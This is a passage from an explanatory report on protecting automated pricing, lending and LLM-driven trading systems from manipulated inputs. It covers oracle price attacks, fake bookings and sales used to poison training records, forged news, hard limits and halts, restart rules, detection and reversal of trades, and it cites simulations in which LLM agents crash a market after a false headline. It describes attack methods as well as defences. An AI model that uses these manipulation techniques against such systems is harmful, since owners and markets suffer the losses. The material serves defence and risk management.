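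The adjustment that makes Ormer's price estimate respond faster can also exaggerate a false price. Ormer's formula averages the medians of a full window and a half window, then multiplies the result by the half-window median divided by the full-window median. If an attacker raised the half-window median to $4 while the full-window median stayed at $1, the formula would give $2.50 × 4, or $10.

### Testing plausibility

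A plausibility check compares a value with data the software already has, such as the previous price or the trading volume. It can stop a large error even if all the sources are genuine and agree. Oosthoek describes two trading platforms, bZx and DDEX, that used prices without validating them. A researcher reported both weaknesses in September 2019, five months before the thefts from bZx.

The threshold is hard to set. If a program rejects any price more than 10% above or below the last one it accepted, an attacker can still raise the price from $1 to $3.97 in 16 steps of 9%. The same check would reject a real crash of 11%. Comparing the price with its average over a long period catches the gradual attack sooner but rejects more genuine changes.

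Xiong and colleagues tested a defence that combines a time-averaged price with a halt when the market price is more than 10% away from that average. Their simulated pool held 100 units of ether and 200,000 USDC, which gave a price of $2,000. Selling 50 units of ether to the pool cut the price to $888.89, a drop of 55.56%. With the defence, the price a lender would read stayed within 5% of $2,000, and the halt took effect.

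The result comes from one attack on one pool, and the paper does not give the length of the averaging window. By simple arithmetic, a drop of that size moves an average by less than 5% if it lasts less than 9% of the window. A longer attack, which the experiment did not include, would move the average further.

Even a small error left after a defence can matter. *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (2024) compared lenders' default settings with past errors in their price feeds. Aave and dForce could absorb an error of about 8%, less than the largest error in the records. One strategy reduced an error of 12.6% to 7.8%. The owner should compare the remaining error with the lender's safety margin, because even a large percentage reduction may leave too much error.

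Software can also look for missing checks before a program goes into use. A code scanner built by Xiong and colleagues correctly flagged 48 of 52 lending and trading programs with known weaknesses of this kind and wrongly flagged five of 108 sound ones. But an existing check can still fail. Oosthoek reports that, although three auditors had reviewed the code of the investment platform Harvest, an error let an attacker bypass a checking function and take $24 million in October 2020.

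Another approach checks the transaction rather than the price. Zeng, Ye and Li (2026), in *Defending the Peg*, trained a model to recognise attacks among transactions waiting to enter a blockchain. It caught 97.7% of attack samples and took less than three milliseconds per transaction. But attacks are rare in real use. If one transaction in 10,000 is an attack and the model wrongly flags 3% of the others, it will raise about 300 false alarms for every attack it catches. The model also can't check transactions that an attacker sends through a private channel.

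### Deciding how much weight the data may carry

Data can pass every check and still deserve limited trust. *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) proposes a trading pool that relies heavily on an outside price just after an update, then gradually gives more weight to its own price. A simple version would be

*price used = weight × outside price + (1 − weight) × pool price*

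Suppose the outside price is $1.20 and the pool's own price is $1. With a weight of 90% on the outside price, the pool uses $1.18. If no update arrives and the weight falls to 45%, it uses $1.09. The paper calls this a soft circuit breaker, because an outage reduces the influence of the old price without stopping trade. But an attacker who can delay updates and move the pool's own price gains influence as the outside price ages.

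The right weight also depends on which error would be expensive. A lender loses money when collateral prices are too high, so it can accept a price fall at once but limit how much a rise counts towards new loans. Hernando-Veciana describes *SecPLF*, a published lending rule of this kind, and notes that it undervalues collateral whose price has really risen.

### True surprises and good forgeries

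These checks work less well for news, because there is often no second source when a story breaks. Plausibility is also a poor test, because news moves prices when it is unexpected, and the true reports that seem least plausible may be the most valuable.

A report's wording isn't enough to show that it is true. A forger can take a real report of an executive's arrest and change only the name and the company. Suppose a trading agent receives 100 arrest reports, of which 90 are true and ten are forgeries of this kind. A filter that reads only the wording can't tell them apart, so blocking five of the forgeries would mean blocking about 45 true reports, and blocking all ten would mean blocking all 90. Evidence has to come from outside the text, such as a call to the company, a regulator's filing or a court record. The filter can still catch careless forgeries, such as the AP tweet that broke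 the agency's style.

Waiting for that evidence costs money if the report is true. If the Emulex release had been true, the price might have stayed at its low of $43, and a trader who waited would have been left with shares worth that much. Because the release was false, a trader who waited had shares worth $105.75 at that day's close.

| Price available if the trader sells at once | Waiting pays if the chance that the report is false is above |
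|---|---|
| $103, just before the headline | 96% |
| $58, the average during the crash | 24% |

A trading agent fast enough to sell at $103 should hardly ever wait for confirmation, so it has the most to lose from a rule that requires it. A slower agent loses much less by waiting, because most of the fall has happened before it can sell. Its owner can therefore require confirmation at fairly low cost. The owner of a fast agent may prefer to let it sell only a small part of the holding on an unconfirmed report.

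The hotel rarely faces this dilemma. Suppose a real concert justifies raising the price by $15, and an employee takes three hours to confirm the concert on the stadium's own calendar. If the hotel sells two rooms an hour for that date, waiting costs it $90 in revenue.

### Verifying bookings and sales

A hotel can't check a false booking against another source as it could a false statement, so it is more useful to look at how much each booking cost the person who made it. For example, a rival might make five false bookings on each of ten expensive nights to make guests look less sensitive to price.

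An identity check might require a separate verified phone number for each booking. At $2 a number, the rival would pay $100 to make the 50 bookings. The check stops one person from creating hundreds of accounts with free email addresses, but the rival's own employees would pass it. Some honest guests will also book elsewhere rather than give more personal details.

If the hotel keeps a $30 deposit when a guest doesn't arrive, the rival's cost rises to $1,500. If the deposit is refundable until the day before, the rival can cancel in time to get it back. Honest guests with uncertain plans may choose a more flexible hotel, so the records will contain fewer of them.

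The hotel could instead train its model only on completed stays. This would exclude all 50 false bookings from the training records unless the rival paid for the rooms and sent people to use them. At $160 each, the rooms would cost the rival $8,000, which the hotel would receive. Training only on completed stays is the strongest of the three defences against false training records, though the false bookings can still keep real guests out in the meantime.

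The main drawback of training only on completed transactions is delay. A booking made in March for a stay in August can't enter the training records until August, and an online shop that excludes returned goods must wait until the return period ends. A hotel that excludes cancelled bookings also loses information from honest guests, including those who cancel because they have found a lower price.

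Completed sales can be cheap to fake. On a marketplace that charges a 15% commission, a seller who secretly buys its own $20 product pays $20 and gets $17 back. If the seller also recovers the product, the fake sale costs $3 plus delivery and never shows up as a return. To detect this, the marketplace would need to check whether the buyer and seller share an address or a payment card.

The hotel can't use completed stays to set its hourly prices, which it has to adjust before guests arrive. It can instead give free-cancellation bookings less weight. If 70% of them usually end in a stay, it can count each one as 0.7 of a booking and each prepaid booking as a full one. This reduces the effect of the rival's false bookings but doesn't eliminate it. None of these checks detects a real customer who refuses to buy in order to bring the price down, so that problem has to be left to learning methods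 that tolerate false records.

### Which checks suit which inputs

The delays and losses in this table are typical consequences of each check, and an owner should measure them on the system's own data.

| Input | Most useful checks | Delay | Honest data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of widely traded assets | Signature, age limit, median of independent sources | Usually seconds | Late updates, and true prices that appear first at one source |
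| Prices of thinly traded tokens | Median or average over time, trading volume, comparison with the token's total value | Minutes to half an hour or more | Sudden true changes |
| Orders on an exchange | Ignore orders until they have stood for several seconds | Seconds | Genuine orders that traders cancel quickly |
| Rivals' prices | Median, and a test that the product or room is really for sale | Minutes | Brief genuine offers that end before the test |
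| Market-moving news | Trace the report to its origin, confirm outside the text | Minutes to hours | True reports that nobody can confirm in time |
| Event listings | Check the venue's own calendar | Minutes to a day | Events that the venue has not yet listed |
| Bookings as a sign of current demand | Identity check, deposit, lower weight for free cancellation | Almost none | Guests who refuse the check or the deposit |
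| Sales as training records | Count only completed, unreturned sales | Weeks to months | Genuine cancellations and returns |
| Product claims | Standard format, independent test or award register | Seconds to days | True claims by new sellers without a test |
| Documents from customers | Confirm with the person or body that supposedly issued them | Minutes to days | Genuine requests when the issuer doesn't reply |

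## Limits, delays and automatic halts outside the model

A forged company notice can pass every check on its source, age and plausibility if it comes from a hacked account and two news sites confirm it by mistake. Only a hard limit on the resulting decision can then reduce the loss. A limit written into a language model's instructions is weaker because the model processes it as text along with everything else, and whatever caused the wrong price may also cause the model to misapply the limit.

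### Starting from a loss the owner can bear

Suppose the hotel can bear to lose $600 in revenue on any one night. With the straight-line demand from the false-bookings example, its best price is $150, and a wrong price costs

*loss per night = ½ × (price − $150)²*

The hotel loses $578 if it charges $116 or $184, so it could use these prices as its floor and ceiling. But a major event can justify a price of $195. If the hotel could fill all 100 rooms at that price, the ceiling would cost it $1,100 a night, almost twice the loss it was meant to prevent. The hotel could let the software exceed $184 once an employee has confirmed the event.

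A limit on quantity follows from the loss on each sale. The shop's cap of 100 units, for example, is right for an owner who can bear to lose $3,000 at $30 a unit. For a trading agent, the equivalent is

*largest position = bearable loss ÷ largest likely fall before anyone can sell*

An owner who can bear to lose $600 on a stock that might fall 30% should hold no more than $2,000 of it.

A lender has to assume that its collateral may turn out to be worthless, so it should cap total loans against each token at the loss it can bear. It can also limit how fast the money leaves:

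*loans per minute = bearable loss ÷ correction time*

Bonzo Lend's false price lasted about 44 minutes. A lender that would take as long to correct a false price, and could bear to lose $440,000, would need to limit lending against that token to $10,000 a minute. The limit has to cover all borrowers together, because an attacker can open many accounts.

The size of an order can be a poor guide to its risk. Wang and Saxena give an example with options, contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. An agent collects $100 for promising to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and also holds the right to sell them at $95. It can lose at most $400. If false text causes it to leave out the right to sell, it can lose $9,900, even though the order contains one fewer contract. The code should calculate the worst outcome of all the contracts together before it sends the order.

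### Five cuts of 15%

A limit on each price change does not limit the total change. The price bounds that Lee and Park tested on pricing agents allowed changes of up to 15% a round. If the hotel used only that rule, five false readings could cut its price from $150 to $67.

| Successive cuts of 15% | Price | Share of the original price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150.00 | 100% |
| One | $127.50 | 85% |
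| Two | $108.38 | 72% |
| Three | $92.12 | 61% |
| Four | $78.30 | 52% |
| Five | $66.56 | 44% |

At one change an hour, this would take five hours. Five increases of 15% would double the price.

A cumulative limit works better than making each step smaller. The software may change the price by up to 15% at once, but never take it more than 20% below a reference price. If the starting and reference prices are both $150, it would have to stop at $120, partway through the second 15% cut. To stay within 20% of the starting price over 24 hourly cuts using smaller steps alone, the hotel would have to limit each cut to about 0.9%. If the same limit applied to increases, a justified 10% rise would take more than ten hours.

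An employee should set the reference price for each date, and the software should be unable to change it. If the hotel used yesterday's price instead, an attacker could lower the price by 20% every day and reach $76.80 on the third day. The cumulative limit also protects dates when the general floor is too low. If New Year's Eve normally costs $300, a floor of $116 would allow a 61% drop, but the cumulative limit stops the price at $240.

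### Delaying large decisions

A lender could pay out small loans immediately but hold large ones for an hour and revalue the collateral before releasing the money. Bonzo's attacker finished borrowing 18 seconds after submitting the false price. With an hour's delay, the routine price update would have arrived before the payout, and the second valuation would have stopped the loans without any action by staff.

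Such a delay also prevents attackers from funding the attack with a flash loan, which they must repay within a single transaction. If a person has to review the decision, the delay should be longer than it usually takes to detect an attack and complete the review. The lender also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the loan in time, and cancelling it is safer than paying it out.

An attacker may split a large loan into many small ones, so the threshold should apply to the total borrowed against the same token within the hour. Delays should not apply to decisions that reduce risk, such as the price correction that took Moonwell five days.

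An hour's delay could cost a trading agent more than acting on a false report. Wang and Saxena instead recommend requiring two separate signals to confirm unusually large or urgent orders. This helps only if the same false report can't produce both signals.

### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, which contains the simulated crash described earlier, also audits 15 academic designs for trading agents. Two people rated each paper against a checklist. For the seven designs with published code, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine the code three times, ran a separate program to search for risky operations and missing limits, and read the disputed lines themselves.

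None of the 15 papers described a halt that works without waiting for a language model, and none of the seven code releases enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the most popular design, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes in its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code has neither.

TradingAgents took more than four minutes to make a decision, even in its fastest configuration. The market's fall after the false AP tweet lasted two to three minutes, so a safeguard that relied on one more decision would have acted only after the fall had ended.

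These findings concern research prototypes, and a control missing from a paper may exist in a product built on it. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so whoever adds that connection could add limits at the same point. Conventional trading programs are already subject to rules of this kind. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. A broker's limit may still be far higher than what a customer can afford to lose.

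The gap probably extends beyond research. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found that 72% of banks lacked AI kill switches or procedures for reporting failures. The figure combines two shortcomings, so the share without a kill switch may be lower.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Wang and Saxena compare their simulated crashes with the best-known real one. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% in a crash that lasted 36 minutes, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). An investor had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster as trading volume rose. If volume rose from 10,000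 contracts a minute to 50,000, its sales would rise from 900 a minute to 4,500.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, and quoted by Mother Jones (2010), reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, by 2:45 pm. The price stopped falling just after that. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, found that the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds and that stop-loss orders for about 400 contracts accounted for them. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price was slightly higher, and it rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

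During those five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). In its statement on the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting buyers return. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose. The selling program had no price limit. It continued until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

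Other automatic halts probably made the crash worse. *Heterogenous criticality* cites the regulators' finding that the sudden fall triggered most participants' own risk limits, which stopped their trading. Some high-frequency firms continued, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. By 2:45, orders waiting to buy a large S&P 500 fund had dropped to a quarter of their morning level. A firm that halts on its own withdraws its offers to buy while others keep selling, a problem that an exchange's pause avoids by stopping buyers and sellers together.

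Afterwards, the SEC reported, the exchanges cancelled trades in 286 securities at prices 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. For a share last priced at $40, the lower cutoff was $16, so a sale at $17 stood. The SEC also worked with the exchanges on automatic pauses for individual stocks.

### How 400 agents crashed a simulated market

Wang and Saxena's simulated market has one stock, whose true value stays at $100 for an hour. Ordinary traders know that value. For every dollar that the price falls below it, they buy 80 shares a second. Under steady selling, the price should therefore settle where their purchases match the sales:

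*fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80*

| Sellers | Shares sold | Time | Fall predicted by this formula | Average fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate selling program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| A program that imitates 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents after one false headline | 112,000 | 4 minutes | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sold fewer shares than the moderate program but did more damage because they sold faster. The formula probably underestimates their effect because it assumes a smooth flow of sales. In the simulation, sales arrived in blocks of 300 shares, and each share moved the price up to five times as far once the market became volatile.

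When agents followed DeepSeek's recorded decisions, the headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The researchers also let GPT-5.6 Luna make fresh decisions as the simulated price moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same as with Luna's recorded decisions.

The crash rate depended heavily on the four-minute decision cycle that all the agents shared. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents to make a crash nearly certain.

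The simulation also assumes that traders know the true value after a shocking headline. Real traders would not, and they might wait before buying, which would deepen the fall. However, the simulation could overstate the fall because nobody in it can publish a denial or halt trading by hand.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

The simulated exchange keeps the price within 5% of its five-minute average and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. No pause occurred in the 300 runs with the false headline.

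If the price falls steadily from $100 to $94 over three minutes, the five-minute average is $98.20, and the lower limit, 5% below that, is $93.29. The price has fallen 6% but is still above the limit. If the limit had been 5% below the starting price, the price would have reached it at $95. A limit based on the recent average has the same weakness as a reference price that follows the attack.

With the pause available, 400 DeepSeek agents still caused an average fall of 8.2%. The imitation of the 2010 crash was faster and triggered two pauses per run, but the agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

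### Immediate freezes and hard loss limits

The researchers then tested controls that each agent's owner or broker could add. A freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell within a minute by more than three standard deviations, a measure of its usual variation in a calm market. Hard limits kept an agent from holding more than 300 shares and stopped its trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, or $900. Both used broker prices and worked without calling the language model.

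| Controls on 400 DeepSeek agents | Average fall after the false headline | Average fall in the imitation of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source blocked the false headline but did not stop agents from selling because the price was falling. When half of the 400 agents accepted a false confirmation from the second source, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and hard limits prevented every crash.

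With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze worked better because it blocked orders before they reached the market.

The action triggered at a loss limit matters as much as the level of the limit. When the researchers replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold the shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents to their own 3% limit, and those agents' sales did the same to others. The effect depends on many accounts having similar thresholds in a thin market, so a single small owner may still have good reason to use a stop-loss.

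When the agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall in the simulation of 2010 deepened to 35.9%. With the freeze and hard limits, the fall was again about 9.2%.

### Honest price moves and trapped sellers

All these controls sometimes stop correct decisions. In a calm hour, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, or about four times in a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. It halted Gemini's agents, which trade more in calm markets, about 16 times a day. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced this to about one halt a day for DeepSeek and ten for Gemini. Combined with hard limits, the looser freeze still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of what it was without agents.

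A halt can also leave an owner holding a stock that is falling for good reason. If an agent holds 300 shares worth $100 each and stops trading at a 3% loss, its owner has lost $900. If the bad news is true and the shares fall to $50, the loss grows to $15,000. Selling at $96 would have limited it to $1,200. A hard loss limit that only halts trading therefore doesn't cap the loss on shares the agent already holds, which is why the position limit is also necessary. The owner should still be able to sell by hand while the agent can't trade.

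Wang and Saxena also simulated true news that reduced the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price far below its new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulated stock lost value only once, and traders knew its new value, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if a company's prospects kept getting worse for hours.

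*Critical Market Crashes* argues more broadly against relying on halts, because they prevent some traders from closing positions and delay the discovery of the right price. It points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict trading halts in 1987 but suffered some of the largest losses. Those countries differed from others in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that halts caused the losses.

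Traders may also sell sooner because they expect a halt. As the price approaches the limit, people who fear being unable to sell later accept worse prices now. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) calls this the magnet effect and describes earlier evidence on price limits as mixed.

A price limit, which rejects extreme prices without stopping trade, is a milder alternative to a halt. In the simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), price limits and circuit breakers were about equally effective at preventing a fall when they had the same price range and time settings. The price limit was less effective with a shorter time setting, and many sell orders accumulated near it. The simulated falls came from mistaken orders in one stock, and the paper warns against applying its results to other causes or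 to whole markets.

### Triggering a halt on purpose

Someone who knows the threshold can attack by deliberately triggering the halt, which can cost little in a thin market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the threshold of three standard deviations is at most about 23 cents, and selling 600 shares at once lowers the price by 24 cents. If the attacker bought the shares back after the price recovered, they would lose roughly $144 before fees, and the halt would freeze 400 accounts for ten minutes. Wang and Saxena did not test this attack, and moving a large company's share price would cost far more.

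A halted system can also miss an opportunity. Suppose the hotel's software freezes all prices when a rival's price looks implausible. On the morning a stadium announces a major concert, a rival arranges a false listing at $60, at almost no cost. The hotel's price stays at $150 instead of rising to $195. If the hotel sells 30 rooms before an employee intervenes, it loses $1,350 in revenue.

The hotel could avoid this by disconnecting only the suspicious listing and keeping its other inputs. In general, a signal that is easy to fake should trigger only a minor response, such as ignoring one source or alerting an employee. The whole system should halt only after something that is more expensive for an attacker to cause, such as completed sales at a loss. The owner should also record which source triggered each halt, since repeated false alarms from the same source may be an attack.

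### Fixed limits and limits based on volatility

A fixed limit is easy to explain and has no inputs for an attacker to manipulate, but it suits only one level of volatility. A limit based on volatility allows larger moves when prices normally vary more. The following example compares three limits on a stock's daily move.

| Limit | Quiet period, standard deviation 0.5% | Volatile period, standard deviation 4% |
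|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5% | Stops at 5%, ten times the usual variation | Stops at 5%, little more than the usual variation |
| Three recent standard deviations | Stops at 1.5% | Stops at 12% |
| Three recent standard deviations, but never above 8% | Stops at 1.5% | Stops at 8% |

If daily moves followed a bell curve, the fixed limit would stop honest trading on about one volatile day in five. The purely volatility-based limit avoids most of those halts, but an attacker can first widen it from 1.5% to 12% by moving a thinly traded price up and down for several days, which raises the measured volatility. Capping the limit at 8% reduces the damage an attacker can do but causes some extra halts.

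Wang and Saxena based their freeze on the variation of a calm market, which an attack in progress can't widen. But the freeze would halt more often in a volatile market. They recommend wider stops with smaller positions when volatility rises. For example, a $20,000 position with a 3% limit and a $5,000 position with a 12% limit both reach their limits after losing $600. If prices can jump past the limit, the position needs to be smaller still.

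### Who may restart the system

Anyone on duty should be able to stop an automated system, because a mistaken halt usually costs less than a continuing attack. Restarting is riskier, and the model should not decide when to do it, since it may still be receiving the false data that caused the halt. The owner can name two people who must both approve a restart, at least one of whom isn't paid based on sales or trading profits.

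A short pause triggered only by price can end automatically. That worked in 2010, when the market mainly needed time for buyers to return. But an advisory committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short after major news, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports. Ending a freeze automatically is also unsafe if the false report is still in the agent's news feed, because the agent may sell as soon as it can. To avoid stopping and starting repeatedly, the software can set a lower volatility threshold for restarting than for stopping. If it froze after a move of three standard deviations, it might wait until moves had stayed below one standard deviation for ten minutes.

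When false data may have caused the halt, Wang and Saxena recommend saving the state of the model and its memory, testing the system against past crises, and replaying the day with clean data to find the corrupted signals. The people responsible for the restart should see at least four pieces of evidence:

- The source of the wrong data, and proof that the system no longer reads it.
- A current price or fact confirmed by someone outside the affected source.
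- A replay in which the system makes a sensible decision with the corrected data.
- A test showing that the limit or freeze still works.

The hotel might be able to collect all four in an hour. In the meantime, it can sell rooms at the last price an employee approved. After the restart, it could limit the software's price changes to 5% in total for the first day, then restore the normal limits if an employee finds nothing unusual.

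## Detecting manipulation, reversing decisions and repairing the model

The hotel can return to a safe price only once someone knows that the current one is wrong. Hard limits reduce the damage until then, but an attack that stays within them can continue for months if nobody checks for it.

### What to monitor

The earliest warning can come from changes in the inputs, such as a source that suddenly disagrees with the others or a burst of new accounts. At Bonzo Lend, a monitor that detected updates outside the normal schedule could have raised an alarm when the attacker's test price appeared, 11 minutes before the theft.

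Monitoring decisions helps detect attacks on inputs that nobody thought to watch. If a pricing system normally reaches its 15% limit once a week and reaches it five times in one morning, an employee should investigate, whichever input is responsible.

The owner should also check who profits. Suppose a shop's largest buyer usually takes 2% of a product's daily sales. If one buyer takes 400 of the 600 units on sale at a low price, the owner should review the price. This check fails when the attacker profits elsewhere, as Mark Jakob did by trading Emulex shares.

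A simple reference model is a second, much cruder calculation of the same decision. The hotel's reference model might take the price for the same date last year, adjust it for inflation, and raise an alarm if the software's price differs by more than 10%. If the reference price is $150, a poisoned price of $170 triggers the alarm, but a poisoned price of $160 doesn't. A justified price of $195 for a concert also triggers it. The reference model must not learn from the same recent bookings as the software, or false records will move both prices together.

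### A real surge and a fake one

Suppose the hotel receives 30 more bookings than normal for a Saturday in June, and its software adds $18 to the price. The guests may be coming to a concert, or a rival may have made the extra bookings with free cancellation. Even a burst of bookings within one hour fits both explanations, because fans often book as soon as a band announces a date.

| Later fact | When the hotel learns it | Real surge | Fake surge |
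|---|---|---|---|
| The venue's own calendar | Within hours | Usually lists an event | Lists nothing |
| Demand at nearby hotels | Within a day or so | Usually rises too | Stays normal, unless the rival attacks them as well |
| Cancellations | By the free-cancellation deadline | About 30% of bookings | Nearly all |
| Arrivals | On the night | Most guests arrive | Almost nobody arrives |

The calendar and nearby demand can help the hotel correct its price in time. Cancellations and arrivals usually come too late for that, but the hotel can still use them to keep false bookings out of its training records. No single fact is conclusive. For example, real guests will also cancel together if the band calls off the concert.

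An attacker can also fake some of the outcomes recorded after a decision. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment on software that predicts whether an online shopper will pay. An attacker can place an order, wait for the shop to record it as fraudulent, then pay late so that the record changes to legitimate. In a small artificial dataset, 12 to 21 poisoned records were enough to make the software misjudge cases the attacker had chosen, while reducing its overall accuracy took 100. The attacker needed to know a lot about the model and its data, but a shop should still keep the original payment date in its records so that late payments don't look like ordinary ones.

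### Ten manipulated prices among 100,000

Suppose a retailer makes 100,000 price changes a day, and ten of them result from manipulation. A detector catches 90% of the manipulated changes and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

*true alarms = 10 × 90% = 9*

*false alarms = 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000*

Only 0.9% of the alarms are true. If each takes five minutes to check, the retailer needs 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time employees. Halting sales after every alarm would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate decisions.

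The right response depends on what it costs and how much loss it prevents. Suppose each manipulated change to a product's price would cost $2,000. Tightening the limits on that product costs $5 in lost sales and prevents $1,500 of the loss. Halting its sales costs $200 and prevents the whole loss.

*value of responding = chance that the alarm is true × loss prevented − cost of the response*

With these figures, tightening is better than doing nothing once the chance exceeds 0.33%, and halting is better than doing nothing once it exceeds 10%. The chance must exceed 39% for halting to be better than tightening, because tightening already prevents most of the loss.

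A second detector can raise the chance that far if it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

| Signal | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is true | Value of tightening | Value of halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | $8 | −$182 |
| Both detectors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | $666 | $695 |

The retailer should therefore tighten limits when the first detector raises an alarm and halt sales when both do. But detectors often make the same mistakes, for example during a Christmas rush. If the second detector also flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, there would be 200 joint false alarms a day, and only about 4% of joint alarms would be true. Tightening limits would then be better than halting sales, even when both detectors raise an alarm. The retailer can measure how often their false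 alarms overlap on a month of data it believes is free of manipulation.

A detector's confidence score can't replace this calculation. Zeng and colleagues' blockchain detector blocks any transaction it scores at 85% or more. They trained it on simulated data in which 5% of transactions were attacks, and made errors on attacks count about 19 times as much as errors on honest transactions, which is roughly equivalent to training on equal numbers of each. If the scores are accurate for an even mix, 85% means odds of 5.7 to 1 that the transaction is an attack. Where only ten transactions in 100,000 are attacks, the same evidence gives odds of 5.7 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.06%.

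### What to do after a strong alarm

The order of the steps matters because some losses are still growing and some evidence will soon disappear.

1. Freeze new decisions and take the wrong price off sale. Stopping the software alone would leave its last price on display.
2. Preserve the inputs, the model, the agent's saved notes and all orders, with their times. An automatic copy should take seconds. It has to come before anyone cleans up the data, since the publisher of a false event listing may delete it.
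3. Switch to a safe price, such as the last one an employee approved. A lender can stop new loans and still accept repayments.
4. Trace every decision that used the false data, starting from the first false record, which may be much older than the first alarm.
5. Reverse whatever is still reversible, starting with the nearest deadline. A parcel that leaves in an hour comes before a booking for August.
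6. Repair the source or the model, test it, and restart under the two-person rule described for halts.

An incomplete search can mislead staff during the tracing step. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI agent that investigates failures at Meta, warns that a search that times out or covers the wrong period does not show that a problem is absent. If a search of the hotel's records fails halfway, staff should mark the remaining bookings as unchecked rather than unaffected.

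### Reversing trades, orders and transfers

The chance of undoing a decision depends mainly on who controls the goods or money and how quickly they move.

| Place | Who can reverse the decision | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US stock market | An officer of the exchange or regulator | Often 30 minutes, at most until trading starts the next day |
| Online shop | The shop or the marketplace | When the parcel leaves |
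| Blockchain | Usually nobody, unless someone can freeze the tokens | When the thief moves the tokens out of reach |

The US regulator FINRA can cancel some off-exchange trades in listed shares. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* usually requires an officer to act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade. Outside normal trading hours, a trade can generally be cancelled if its price is at least 20% away from the previous sale for shares costing up to $25, 10% for shares between $25 and $50, and 6% for more expensive ones. During normal hours, FINRA reviews few trades because automatic price bands should already have blocked the extreme ones. The New York Stock Exchange proposed narrowing its own reviews for the same reason in a filing reproduced by Justia (2022).

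These rules offer little help to the owner of a deceived trading agent. FINRA's *11891. General* defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in its terms, such as the price or the number of shares. A sale at the market price has no such error, even if false news prompted it. FINRA also treats manipulation through hacked or falsely opened accounts as fraud, which these rules do not cover.

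A gradual fall can escape the thresholds too. Suppose a share costs $40 after hours, and a false report leads agents to sell it in 25 steps, each 1% below the last. The price ends at about $31, but no sale is close to 10% below the previous one. FINRA may choose a different reference price in exceptional conditions, but an owner can't count on that. After the flash crash of 2010, the threshold was 60%. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, compared with the SEC's figure of 286 securities.

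Online shops have more freedom to cancel, but only for a short time. On 12 December 2014, an error in RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices automatically, cut the prices of thousands of products on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch* (2014) attributes the drop to a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts, not an attack. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that the tool set prices below the minimums sellers had chosen. A limit enforced by a separate program might still have worked.

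Wrong prices also remained after the fault was fixed. *Amazon merchants at risk following 1p computer glitch* (Bold, 2014) quotes the tool's chief executive as saying that new prices were correct within about an hour of the first report. Correcting the wrong prices already sent to Amazon took a few more hours.

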